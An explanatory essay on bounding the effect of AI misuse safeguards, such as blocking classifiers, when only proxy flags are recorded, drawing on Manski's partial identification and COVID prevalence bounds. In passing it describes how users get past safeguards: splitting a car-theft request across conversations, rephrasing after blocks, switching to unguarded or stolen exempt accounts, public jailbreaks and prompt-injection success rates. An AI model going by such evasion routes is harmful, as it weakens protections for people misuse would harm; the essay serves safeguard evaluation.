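# Bounding the effect of AI safeguards on misuse when harm is unobserved and only proxy flags are recorded

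## Why harm goes unrecorded, and what bounds can still say

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to prevent misuse, which is the use of an AI system for a prohibited harmful purpose. A common safeguard is a blocking classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and stops the dangerous ones. Companies that run safeguards rarely learn which users misused the system anyway. They have only flags, such as a hit from a detector, a report from another user, or a banned account. Partial identification, a branch of econometrics, is used to find bounds when information is missing in this way. Bounds are all the values of a quantity that fit both the data and the analyst's stated assumptions.

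Suppose a company switches a safeguard on for one million randomly chosen accounts and leaves it off for another million. A separate detector scans both groups and flags 1,000 accounts (0.10%) in the group without the safeguard and 600 (0.06%) in the group with it, or 40% fewer.

The safeguard may have cut misuse by 40%, but the flags alone can't establish that. Suppose there are no false flags and 2,000 accounts in the group without the safeguard misuse the system. The detector catches half of them, which gives the 1,000 flags. If it also catches half in the other group, the 600 flags there come from 1,200 misusers, and misuse fell by 40%. But people who run into a block may rephrase their request or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and the detector may then catch only 30% of them. In that case the 600 flags come from 2,000 misusers, and misuse hasn't changed. At a catch rate of 20%,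 there are 3,000 misusers, and misuse rose by half. The records are identical in all three cases, so the company needs an argument from outside them to rule out even an increase.

### Why nobody records the outcome

A log records text, but whether that text amounts to misuse often depends on what the user wants it for. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about key weaknesses in national strategies against biological threats. The answer is useful for teaching and defence, but also to an attacker. In another example, a user splits questions about stealing a car across two conversations, asking in one how to reach the ignition switch behind a key cylinder and in the other which wires have to touch. Either question could come from someone repairing an old car, so a reviewer who read both conversations in full would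 still have to guess the user's intent.

Harm in the world is the damage that misuse causes outside the system. It happens later and somewhere else, such as on a victim's phone or in a company's accounts department. People and institutions often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, as Bengio and colleagues note, and investigators find it hard to trace AI-generated content back to whoever made it. Most of the evidence on such content comes from databases of reported incidents. Some comes from surveys. In one survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. This figure measures harm, but it can't be linked to a particular AI system or to whether a safeguard was on at the time.

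Bengio and colleagues list the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. They add that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, and that better access to deployment and usage data would help. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited evidence partly to how fast models and attacks change, which makes it hard for researchers to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

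Test results, by contrast, are plentiful. The same update reports that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection (feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards) still succeeded about half the time against models released up to mid-2025. Testers can measure this rate because they know that every attempt is an attack. In deployment, nobody knows how many attempts there are, who makes them, or how many people give up after the first refusal. Accuracy in tests may also not carry over to deployment. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which tools for detecting deepfakes did about 50% worse on deepfakes in real circulation than on the usual benchmarks. A company that takes its detector's catch rate from a benchmark may therefore have the rate badly wrong.

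### What the same account would have done

Saying that a safeguard prevented misuse means comparing what the same account would do with the safeguard and without it. Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes. Most accounts would not misuse the system in either case, and some would misuse it in both. The safeguard stops some accounts that would otherwise have misused the system, and conceivably provokes a few that would not have. The average effect is p1 − p0, where p1 is the misuse rate if every account had the safeguard and p0 is the rate if none did. A negative number means less misuse.

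No account lives through both versions. As Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, puts it, data on the effects of treatments are inherently censored, because each person or unit experiences only one of the treatments under comparison. Random assignment gets around this for averages. A coin toss decides who gets the safeguard, so the two groups are alike apart from chance, and each can stand in for what the other would have done. (Without random assignment the problem is harder, and bounds that use no further assumptions generally leave the direction of the effect open.)

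In the invented case, the coin toss solves only this part of the problem. It would let the company compare p1 with p0 if it could see them, but it can see only the flag rates, q1 and q0. Their difference is a good estimate of the safeguard's effect on flags. How closely that matches the effect on misuse depends on the detector.

Flags are proxies for the outcome, but in much of the literature on causal inference, a "proxy" is a stand-in for a hidden confounder, an unrecorded trait that influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds for problems with a hidden confounder. Suppose customers choose whether to turn a safeguard on, and cautious customers both choose it more often and misuse the system less. Caution is the hidden trait, and a customer's line of business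 might serve as a rough measure of it. The paper's method can then bound the safeguard's effect on misuse, provided that misuse is recorded. Its formulas start from the average outcome among treated and untreated people, which a company with only flags doesn't have.

### More accounts would not help

With 1,000 flags in one group and 600 in the other, sampling error is already small. The difference is 400 flagged accounts per million, give or take about 80 at the 95% confidence level. If the company ran the experiment on 100 million accounts per group, it would know the difference to within about 8 per million, but it still wouldn't know whether the detector catches half of the misusers in the second group or a fifth of them.

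Manski separates identification from statistical inference by imagining a sample of unlimited size. Identification concerns what a researcher could conclude from that sample, and statistical inference concerns how much weaker the conclusions get when the sample is finite. Larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make, but new kinds of inference require either new knowledge about the population or a different way of collecting data. For a company with a safeguard, the new knowledge might be a defensible claim about how the detector errs, and the different way of collecting data might be an audit that closely reviews randomly chosen accounts, including unflagged ones.

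### Eighty known outcomes and twenty unknown

The basic method fits into an example with 100 accounts. Treat them as the whole population, so that sampling error plays no part. Investigators establish the truth for 80 of them and find 8 misusers. The other 20 users deleted their histories, and nobody can say what they did. The overall misuse rate is a weighted average of the two parts:

$$p = 0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times u$$

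Here 0.10 is the misuse rate among the 80 known accounts and u is the rate among the 20 unknown ones. We can't learn u from the data, but it is a share, so it lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on p is 8%, if none of the 20 misused the system, and the upper bound is 28%, if all of them did. Every whole number of misusers in between is equally compatible with the records. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. Their width is 20 percentage points, the same as the share of unknown accounts, so it would not shrink if there were a million accounts with the same share unknown.

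An analyst who wants one number can assume that the 20 resemble the 80, which gives 10%. The records can't show whether this assumption is true, and it may not be, since people who deleted their histories may have had a reason to.

The bounds on a difference between two groups are wider still, because the widths of the two groups' bounds add up. Suppose that another 100 accounts have a safeguard, and that investigators again settle 80 cases and find 4 misusers. The misuse rate in this group lies between 4% and 24%, compared with 8% to 28% in the group without the safeguard. The effect of the safeguard is then at best 4 minus 28, or −24 points, and at worst 24 minus 8, or +16 points. Although misuse is half as common with the safeguard among the known accounts, the data do not rule out that the safeguard increased it. If only 3 accounts in each group had stayed unknown, with the same 8 and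 4 misusers among the rest, the effect would lie between −7 and −1 points, a range that excludes zero.

### Where the method comes from

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the use of bounds to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression line when the data contain measurement error, and to work by Jacob Marschak and William Andrews on production functions in 1944. The economist Charles Manski began the systematic study of bounds. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (a 1988 working paper, published as a journal article in 1989), he applied the calculation above to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20% (21/106) and 59% (63/106).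 Manski extended the approach to treatment effects in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989, published as an article in 1990).

Manski says such simple arithmetic took so long partly because of a "historical fixation of econometrics on point identification", the habit of asking only whether the data determine a single value. Conventional wisdom also held that bounds are hard to estimate and rarely informative. The second complaint has some merit, as the range from −24 to +16 shows. Another reason was that economists mostly studied averages of quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the logarithm of wages. The method cannot bound those averages, because one extreme value among the missing cases can move them anywhere. Misuse is a yes-or-no outcome, so its rate always has a floor and a ceiling, but bounding the average financial loss per account requires a defensible maximum.

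This research led to the practice of computing bounds from the data alone, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) describes the trade-off as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make the inference less credible. People who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the widest bounds, so a company and its critics might start from those.

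### When every record exists but some are wrong

Unlike the Minneapolis survey, flag data have an entry for every account, but an unknown share of the entries is wrong. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, extended the method to this situation. Statisticians had mostly looked for estimates that data errors would not change much. Manski and Horowitz argued that when the data do not determine a quantity, it is more natural to estimate bounds on it.

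The analyst has to supply one number, a ceiling on the share of wrong entries. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), an earlier version of the work, shows that the true rate differs from the recorded rate by at most that ceiling, and must lie between 0 and 100%. Suppose that up to 1% of entries are wrong, the low end of a range of 1% to 10% that Horowitz and Manski quote from the statistical literature as typical of routine data. Then the misuse rate lies between 0 and 1.10% without the safeguard and between 0 and 1.06% with it, so the effect lies between −1.10 and +1.06 percentage points. The observed drop in flags was 0.04 points. Because misuse is rare, a record that is 99.9% correct can still be wrong about nearly all of it. The bounds exclude zero only if the ceiling is below 0.02% of the entries in each group, or 200 accounts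 in a million.

The bounds are much tighter under the stronger assumption that errors are independent of the truth, as when a storage fault scrambles entries at random. Horowitz and Manski call such data contaminated. With the same 1% ceiling, the misuse rate without the safeguard could then be at most 0.101%, barely above the flag rate. But this assumption is hard to believe for flags, because it implies that the detector catches at least 99% of misusers, who have a reason to hide. The safer starting point is the weaker assumption that the data are corrupted, meaning that errors may depend on the truth in any way.

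Even so, a single ceiling on errors is too crude, because it treats a misuser the detector missed and an innocent user it flagged as the same kind of mistake. At most 1,000 accounts in one group and 600 in the other can be wrongly flagged, because that is how many were flagged in total, and a company can check those accounts one by one. The missed misusers are among the other 1,998,400 accounts, which nobody has checked.

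## Stating the effect and choosing the comparison

Before a company can say anything about misusers among those unchecked accounts, it has to decide what to count. It could count messages, conversations, accounts, or people, some of whom hold several accounts. Suppose that misusers who run into the safeguard split their requests into smaller pieces and try again. The log of the invented experiment might then give these totals:

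| Unit | Flagged without safeguard | Flagged with safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Conversations | 2,000 | 1,800 | −10% |
| Messages | 5,000 | 6,000 | +20% |

All three rows describe the same events. With the safeguard on, fewer accounts had flagged messages, but those that did had ten each instead of five.

The account is a better unit of analysis than the message here because the company randomly assigned accounts, not messages, to the two groups. Random assignment of accounts doesn't make the messages in the two groups comparable, because the safeguard changes how many messages people send. Even an innocent user whose question is blocked may send three more messages to get it answered.

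Published rates also depend heavily on the unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages. These are signs of distress, not misuse, but the counting problem is the same. For suicide, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the definitions also differ. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The length of the period matters too. If 0.07% of a stable user base shows signs each week, the share over a year could range from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to about 3.6%, if they are different people every week.

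For the most serious kinds of misuse, a single message is too small a unit of analysis. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assumes that an amateur would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Many of those queries could pass for coursework on their own. The ideal unit would be the person, but a company sees accounts and can link them only through clues such as a shared payment card or device.

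### Attempts, help and harm

A user can attempt misuse, get help from the system, and then cause harm. A blocking classifier acts on the second step. Suppose each group has one million accounts, of which 2,000 ask for something prohibited. All 2,000 get it when the safeguard is off, and the safeguard blocks 800 of them when it is on. The effect on attempts is zero, and the effect on help is −800 accounts per million, a 40% reduction. Harm may fall by more or less than 40%, depending on how likely the blocked users were to cause harm compared with the other 1,200.

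Misuse here means that the user got the help. A detector that reads only requests measures attempts, so it has to read the answers too. It also has to exclude exchanges that the safeguard stopped, because flags on those would be false and would occur only in the group with the safeguard.

### Percentage points or percentages

The effect can be stated as an absolute change (p1 − p0) or as a ratio (p1 divided by p0). For flags, the absolute change is −0.04 percentage points and the ratio is 0.6. If the rate for business customers had fallen from 1.00% to 0.96%, the absolute change would also be −0.04 percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.96.

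A company that wants to weigh prevented misuse against the harm of blocking innocent users needs the absolute effect, because it gives the number of cases. The ratio is more useful for comparing populations with very different amounts of misuse, but it can become very large if p0 is close to zero. With the 1% ceiling on wrong entries, for instance, p0 could be anything from 0 to 1.10%, so the ratio has no upper limit, while the difference still has one.

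It is easy to mix units and scales without noticing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a blocking classifier on 5,000 sampled conversations, in which refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this per-conversation increase with a newer version's per-query refusal rate, 0.05%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because a classifier has many chances to refuse in a long conversation. The second paper also gives a per-query rate of 0.073% for an earlier-generation system. Measured against that rate, refusals fell by about a third, rather than the seven eighths implied by comparing 0.05% with 0.38%.

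### What each flag records

| Record | What triggers it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier hit | A score for a message or exchange passes a threshold | Text that resembles the classifier's training examples of misuse, whatever the user's purpose |
| User report | Someone sees the content, objects to it, and takes the trouble to complain | Content that reached a person who minded |
| Account ban | A reviewer or an automatic rule finds the evidence against an account sufficient | A decision, often made well after the misuse and often prompted by earlier hits or reports |
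| Block by the safeguard | The safeguard's own score passes its threshold | An answer that the user did not get |

Users rarely report misuse in private chats, where the misuser is often the only witness. A ban also shortens the record, since an account closed on the third day can't be flagged on the tenth.

The safeguard's own blocks can't be the flag used to evaluate it. Without the safeguard there are no blocks, so counting blocks as misuse would make any safeguard look harmful. A rise in blocks could mean that more people are attempting misuse or that the classifier has improved. Blocks also exclude the misuse that matters most for the evaluation, which is what the safeguard let through.

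Running a copy of the safeguard as a silent detector in both groups doesn't help either. In the group with the safeguard on, it has already stopped every exchange its copy would flag, so the copy would find nothing among the answers that got through. The safeguard would look perfect even if half of all misusers got past it.

The detector therefore has to be separate from the safeguard. Anthropic uses fast classifiers to block misuse in real time and more powerful ones to review the traffic afterwards, when speed matters less. Two classifiers with similar training may still miss the same things. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on some 7,000 exchanges from testers who were trying to get past safeguards. The scores of two separate classifier models agreed more closely with each other than with those of a probe, a low-compute test that uses the guarded model's internal activations,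 although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. A detector built differently from the safeguard will probably miss fewer of the things the safeguard misses.

### Four ways to compare

In a random holdout, the company withholds the safeguard from randomly chosen accounts and compares them with the rest over the same period. Changes in the news, the season or the underlying model affect both groups equally. The company has to count every account in its original group, even if the account later gets an exemption, or the groups stop being comparable. Random assignment doesn't make the measurements equally accurate in both groups. In a field experiment in Kenya, Deutschmann and Tjernström compared farmers' reports of their acreage with GPS measurements and found that farmers in the treatment group misreported less. A safeguard could likewise change how often the detector is right.

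In a staged rollout, accounts get the safeguard in waves until everyone has it. If the company assigns accounts to waves at random, this is a random holdout with an end date. Attackers may need longer than the rollout to adapt, so the comparison may not show how well the safeguard works once they have. The safeguard may also change during the rollout. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a vulnerability, so a month-long trial may measure several versions of the safeguard.

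Because it needs no holdout, a before-and-after comparison is the easiest kind to run but also the least trustworthy. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in production traffic, relative to the August 2025 version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations found a 39% drop. On an automated test, the failure rate fell from 73% for the August version to 8%. The choice of baseline and conversations alone can change the estimate substantially. OpenAI also warns that its measurement tools change over time, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A new detector can therefore produce the same before-and-after difference as a new safeguard.

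In a shadow run, a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues did this with traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe screened every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. Based on both scores, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. A million queries would therefore produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals.

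A shadow run is a good way to learn a safeguard's computing cost and to set an upper limit on wrongful refusals, since at most 500 innocent queries per million could have been refused. It can also test two versions on the same traffic, so differences between users don't affect the comparison.

A shadow run can't show how people respond to blocking, because it blocks nobody. No user rephrases, gives up, opens a second account or goes to another provider in response. Every account in the run is an account without the safeguard, so the run gives information about p0 but none about p1. Even the refusal rate may change when the safeguard goes live. It would rise if refused users tried five more times, and fall if they left after the first refusal.

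Cunningham and colleagues separately had testers attack the live system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and the testers did respond to blocks. But they were seeking bounties, so their persistence is weak evidence of how many ordinary misusers would give up.

### When nobody tossed a coin

Companies often switch a safeguard on for some accounts and not others for reasons of their own. Anthropic, for example, exempts customers with a legitimate need after checking the organisation's legitimacy and security. These customers presumably misuse the system less than others, with or without a safeguard, so little misuse among them doesn't mean that safeguards are pointless.

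Manski worked out in 1990 how much such data can establish on their own. Suppose, generously, that the company sees all misuse perfectly. Let c be the share of accounts with the safeguard, m1 the misuse rate among them, and m0 the rate among the others. The two rates that define the effect are then

$$p_1 = c\,m_1 + (1-c)\,u_1, \qquad p_0 = (1-c)\,m_0 + c\,u_0$$

Here u1 is the misuse rate that accounts without the safeguard would have had with it, and u0 is the rate that accounts with the safeguard would have had without it. Nobody can observe either, and each can be anything from 0 to 1. The effect p1 − p0 is smallest when u1 = 0 and u0 = 1, and largest when u1 = 1 and u0 = 0:

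$$c\,m_1 - (1-c)\,m_0 - c \;\le\; p_1 - p_0 \;\le\; c\,m_1 - (1-c)\,m_0 + (1-c)$$

The width of the interval is c + (1 − c) = 1, or 100 percentage points, whatever the data. If half of the accounts are covered, and the misuse rate is 0.06% among covered accounts and 0.10% among the rest, the effect lies between −50.02 and +49.98 points. With 99% covered and the same rates, it lies between −98.94 and +1.06 points.

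Molinari points out that these bounds are half as wide as the range possible before seeing any data (−100 to +100 points), but that they always include zero, so the data alone cannot show whether the safeguard helps. Assuming that a safeguard never provokes misuse caps the effect at zero and leaves the lower bound unchanged, but the direction of the effect then comes entirely from the assumption. Random assignment removes the problem because u1 then equals m1 and u0 equals m0, apart from chance.

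### Difference-in-differences

When random assignment is out of reach, analysts usually add an assumption about how the groups compare. Suppose one region gets the safeguard in June and another does not, and suppose for the moment that misuse is visible:

| Misuse rate | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Region with the safeguard from June | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Region without it | 0.12% | 0.10% |

To find the effect in the region with the safeguard, the analyst needs to know what its June misuse rate would have been without the safeguard. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes three common ways to estimate this missing rate. If nothing but the safeguard changed between May and June, the missing rate is 0.09% and the effect is −0.03 points. If the two regions would have had the same June rate without the safeguard, the missing rate is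 0.10% and the effect is −0.04 points. With difference-in-differences, the analyst assumes that both regions would have followed the same trend. Misuse in the other region fell by 0.02 points, so the missing rate is 0.07% and the effect is −0.01 points.

Dominitz and Manski question whether any of these equalities holds exactly, and recommend replacing each with a limit on how far its two sides may differ. If the regional trends may differ by up to 0.02 points, the missing rate is between 0.05% and 0.09%, and the effect is between −0.03 and +0.01 points. The analyst can conclude that misuse fell only by assuming that the trends differ by less than 0.01 points. If the analyst also assumes that the missing rate is within 0.01 points of the May rate, it must be between 0.08% and 0.09%, and the effect is between −0.03 and −0.02 points. If no value satisfies all the limits, at least one of them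 is wrong.

Relying on flags makes this harder because flags misclassify some uses. Meyer and Mittag, in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, cite a 1998 result by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton for yes-or-no outcomes recorded with error. If the errors are unrelated to the traits under study, measured effects differ from the true ones in proportion to the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Under that condition, a detector that misses half of all misuse and almost never flags innocent use would show about half of the true effect.

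However, the detector may well be more accurate in one region than in the other. Suppose the safeguard has no effect and misuse rises by 0.10 points in both regions. If the detector catches 60% of misuse in the region with the safeguard and 40% in the other, perhaps because it works better in one language, flags rise by 0.06 and 0.04 points. Difference-in-differences then gives an increase of 0.02 points, even though misuse rose equally in both regions and the detector never changed.

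The company may also be wrong about which accounts had the safeguard. An outside developer's app might bypass it, or the records might give the wrong start date. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models*, studied this error, assuming that the recorded groups would have followed the same trend without treatment. They found that the estimate equals one weighted effect minus another. The first is the effect on treated units recorded as treated, multiplied by their share of the recorded treatment group. The second is the effect on treated units recorded as untreated, multiplied by their share of the recorded comparison group.

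The minus sign can give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose 90% of the accounts recorded as covered really had the safeguard, which cut misuse among them by 0.01 points, and 20% of the accounts recorded as uncovered also had it, which cut misuse among those by 0.10 points. The estimate is then 0.9 × (−0.01) − 0.2 × (−0.10), or +0.011 points, so a safeguard that reduced misuse in both sets of accounts appears to have increased it. If the effect were the same in both sets, the estimate would have the right sign and 70% of the right size. Denteh and Kédagni show more generally that the estimate shrinks toward zero without changing sign if the recording errors are unrelated to outcomes and a further monotonicity condition holds. A company can avoid most of this problem by logging whether the safeguard was running for every exchange.

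### When the groups affect each other

So far we have assumed that each account's behaviour depends only on its own safeguard. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and they call violations of it interference. Interference is a concern here because people who misuse AI systems have good reasons to adjust what they do on one account in response to the safeguards on others.

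The simplest way for misusers to switch groups is to use a second account. Suppose that the safeguard stops nobody and that each group would otherwise have had 800 flagged accounts. If 200 misusers who run into blocks switch to accounts they hold in the group without the safeguard, the detector flags 600 accounts in one group and 1,000 in the other. These are the numbers in the invented experiment, but the total is still 1,600. Each person who switches adds two to the gap, because one group loses a flagged account and the other gains one. After a full rollout there would be no unguarded accounts to switch to, so the 40% drop would be a poor forecast of the safeguard's effect. Some of the 200 might then give up, in which case the safeguard would do some good. Misusers could also avoid the safeguard by using exempt accounts, and Anthropic lists theft of an exempt customer's access key among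 the threats it considers.

Shared techniques are harder to handle. During a small trial, few attackers encounter the safeguard or have a reason to look for a way around it. After a full rollout, many people are looking, and one of them may post a method that works for everybody. The trial would then overstate the safeguard's lasting effect. However, more attacks also give the company more examples to learn from, which would tend to strengthen the safeguard.

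Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks (prompting methods that get past safeguards) to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Even if that is right, a 30-day trial could include three to six such days, on which many accounts get past the safeguards at once. The usual margin of error assumes that accounts act independently, so it would be too small.

The company could reduce the problem by assigning treatment at random to whole clusters, either accounts that share a payment card or device or entire organisations. This leaves fewer independent units, and careful misusers will keep their accounts unlinked. As Molinari notes, Manski extended his bounds in 2013 to cases where one person's outcome depends on everyone's treatment, but applying them requires some claim about who influences whom.

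### Is it right to leave people unprotected?

In a holdout, the company withholds a safeguard it believes works from some accounts, and the people those accounts might harm never agreed to the experiment. A month-long holdout may be acceptable for spam, particularly if the detector keeps running and the company still bans the worst offenders, but a holdout is very hard to defend for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy requires robust protection against such misuse for its more capable models, and leaving a million accounts without the safeguard would be difficult to reconcile with that requirement.

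The company can instead compare two versions of the safeguard, or two thresholds, so that every account has some protection. Cunningham and colleagues describe two suitable versions. The newer one needs about an eighth of the older one's computing power but refuses more queries (0.050% against 0.036%). Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the newer version and five in 569,000 attempts on the older. The older version's rate would give about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so these counts don't establish which is safer. But expert testers outside the bounty programme broke the older version with a universal jailbreak, so a cautious company might prefer to compare two thresholds of the newer one.

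Comparing two versions of a safeguard doesn't measure the effect of having one rather than none. The difference between two decent versions is also likely to be small, so bounds of a given width are more likely to include zero. But once a company has committed to having a safeguard, which version to use is often the only choice left.

### The running example in full

The invented company runs a 30-day trial on its two million accounts to test its safeguard, a blocking classifier meant to reduce help with fraud. An account counts as misused if its user got help with fraud at least once during the trial. In both groups, the detector scans the exchanges that the model answered and flags an account at its first hit. Nobody acts on the flags until the trial ends, so they can't change anyone's behaviour. The example also assumes that misusers neither move between the groups nor share techniques.

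| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | Flag rate without the safeguard | 0.10% |
| q1 | Flag rate with the safeguard | 0.06% |
| p0 | Misuse rate without the safeguard | unknown |
| p1 | Misuse rate with the safeguard | unknown |
| s | Sensitivity, the share of misused accounts that the detector flags | unknown |
| f | False-flag rate, the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags | unknown |

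In either group, the flags come partly from misused accounts and partly from innocent ones:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

s and f may differ between the groups. If the detector wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand, all 1,000 flags in the group without the safeguard could be false positives.

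## Bounds from flags that are equally accurate with and without the safeguard

The same 1,000 flags would appear if all one million accounts misused the system and the detector caught one in a thousand of them. Every misuse rate in between fits as well. A detector that picked 0.1% of accounts at random would have s = f = 0.001, and it would flag about 1,000 accounts whatever the users had done. A company that knows nothing about s and f therefore can't exclude any value of p0 or p1 between 0 and 1, so the effect, p1 − p0, could be anything from −1 to +1.

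The company knew that much before it ran the experiment. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) shows the same thing with an invented randomised trial whose outcome, on a six-point scale, is recorded with error. With random assignment alone, the bounds on the effect were as wide as the scale allows. Finkelstein and colleagues could exclude a zero effect once they assumed that the treatment never lowers the true outcome and that a higher true outcome never lowers the recorded one. Assuming limits on the size and frequency of errors narrowed the bounds much further.

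Randomising the safeguard does not narrow the bounds on its effect if the company sees only flags and knows nothing about how the detector errs. The bounds are then 200 percentage points wide, compared with 100 for Manski's bounds, which apply when a company sees all misuse but doesn't randomise.

### Splitting misuse into flagged and unflagged parts

Suppose reviewers go through all the flagged accounts and find that 80% in each group are true misuse. This share is the detector's precision, v. Total misuse is then the sum of a flagged part and an unflagged part:

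$$p = v\,q + w\,(1-q)$$

The miss rate among the unflagged, w, is the share of unflagged accounts engaged in misuse. In the group without the safeguard, p0 = 0.8 × 0.001 + w × 0.999. The reviewers have established the first term, 0.0008, but w could be anything from 0 to 1, so p0 lies between 0.0008 and 0.9998. In the group with the safeguard, p1 lies between 0.00048 and 0.99988. The effect therefore lies between −0.9993 and +0.9991. Checking every flagged account has narrowed the range of possible effects, originally 200 percentage points wide, by 0.16 percentage points.

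Most people would also accept that misuse is no more common among unflagged accounts than among flagged ones. Under that assumption, w is at most 0.8, and so is p0, because it is an average of the rates in the two groups. That still allows 800,000 misusers in a million accounts. The limit loosens as the detector's precision improves, and at a precision of 0.95 it allows 950,000.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used this method early in the pandemic, when few people had taken a test. They split the population into people who had tested positive and people who had not. The second group included both untested people and people who had tested negative, and some of each were infected.

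Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were always right, which medical experts thought was nearly true. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative result were infected. At first they assumed nothing about people who had not been tested. By 6 April 2020, only 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test, so the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

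To narrow the bounds, Manski and Molinari used the rules on who could get a test. People usually needed symptoms or contact with an infected person, so they could credibly assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive. If 40% of the 80.5% that were negative came from infected people, the infection rate among tested people was 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805, or 0.517, which is the upper limit for the whole population. The lower limit is 0.001, which is the rate if no untested person was infected. The bounds were 0.008 to 0.645 for New York and 0.003 to 0.510 for Italy.

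These bounds are wide, but they did exclude 12.5%, a figure in circulation for Italy, as the share of infected people who had died by 6 April. That figure was the share of confirmed cases who had died. Manski and Molinari's lower limit on infections implied that at most 8.6% of infected people had died by then, if the records of deaths were accurate. Manski and Molinari also tried adding an expert's guess that 25% to 50% of infections cause no symptoms, without endorsing it. This raised the lower limits by about a third and did not change the upper limits.

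### Why sensitivity is a better starting point

Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected to the assumption about negative results. If at least 10% of people who test negative are infected, then at least 10% of tested people are infected, even if every test comes back negative. For the same reason, the upper limit can never fall below 40%. If 10% of tests are positive, the assumption also implies that the test detects only 22% to 53% of infected people, which Stoye considered far too low to be plausible.

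Stoye instead assumed that the test's sensitivity was between 70% and 95%, the range medical studies supported at the time. If the test catches at least 70% of infected people and 19.5% of tests are positive, at most 0.195/0.7, or 27.9%, of tested people are infected. He kept the assumption that untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested people, so 27.9% is also the upper limit for Illinois as a whole.

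| 6 April 2020 | Share of tests positive | Manski and Molinari's bounds | Stoye's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 19.5% | 0.001 to 0.517 | 0.001 to 0.279 |
| New York | 40.8% | 0.008 to 0.645 | 0.007 to 0.583 |
| Italy | 18.4% | 0.003 to 0.510 | 0.002 to 0.263 |

Stoye narrowed the bounds further by restricting selectivity, which he measured as infected people's odds of being tested divided by uninfected people's odds. If this ratio was at least 2, the upper limits fall to 0.162 in Illinois, 0.414 in New York and 0.153 in Italy. If it was at least 5, they fall to 0.089, 0.264 and 0.084, but Stoye considered this assumption restrictive and useful mainly for showing how the bounds change with the assumed selectivity.

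The narrower bounds mattered for a dispute at the time about whether COVID-19 was any deadlier than influenza. With data up to 24 April, Manski and Molinari's assumptions imply that at least 0.10% of infected Italians had died, which is close to figures for influenza. Under Stoye's basic assumptions, the minimum is 0.26%. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* gets even narrower intervals by modelling who gets a test, but it includes a warning to policymakers that bounds allowing for errors in the model would be wider.

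Stoye's objection also applies to flags. Assuming a miss rate among unflagged accounts largely amounts to assuming how much misuse there is. An analyst who assumes that at least 0.1% of unflagged accounts are misused has assumed at least 1,000 misused accounts per million unflagged ones before looking at the logs. Sensitivity describes the detector, so an assumption about it can be true whether misuse is rare or common. Companies are also better able to defend such an assumption, because people who test detectors usually report sensitivity and false-flag rates. Even so, a range is safer than a single benchmark figure.

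### From flag rates to misuse rates

To turn sensitivity and the false-flag rate into a misuse rate, start from the equation for a group's flag rate:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

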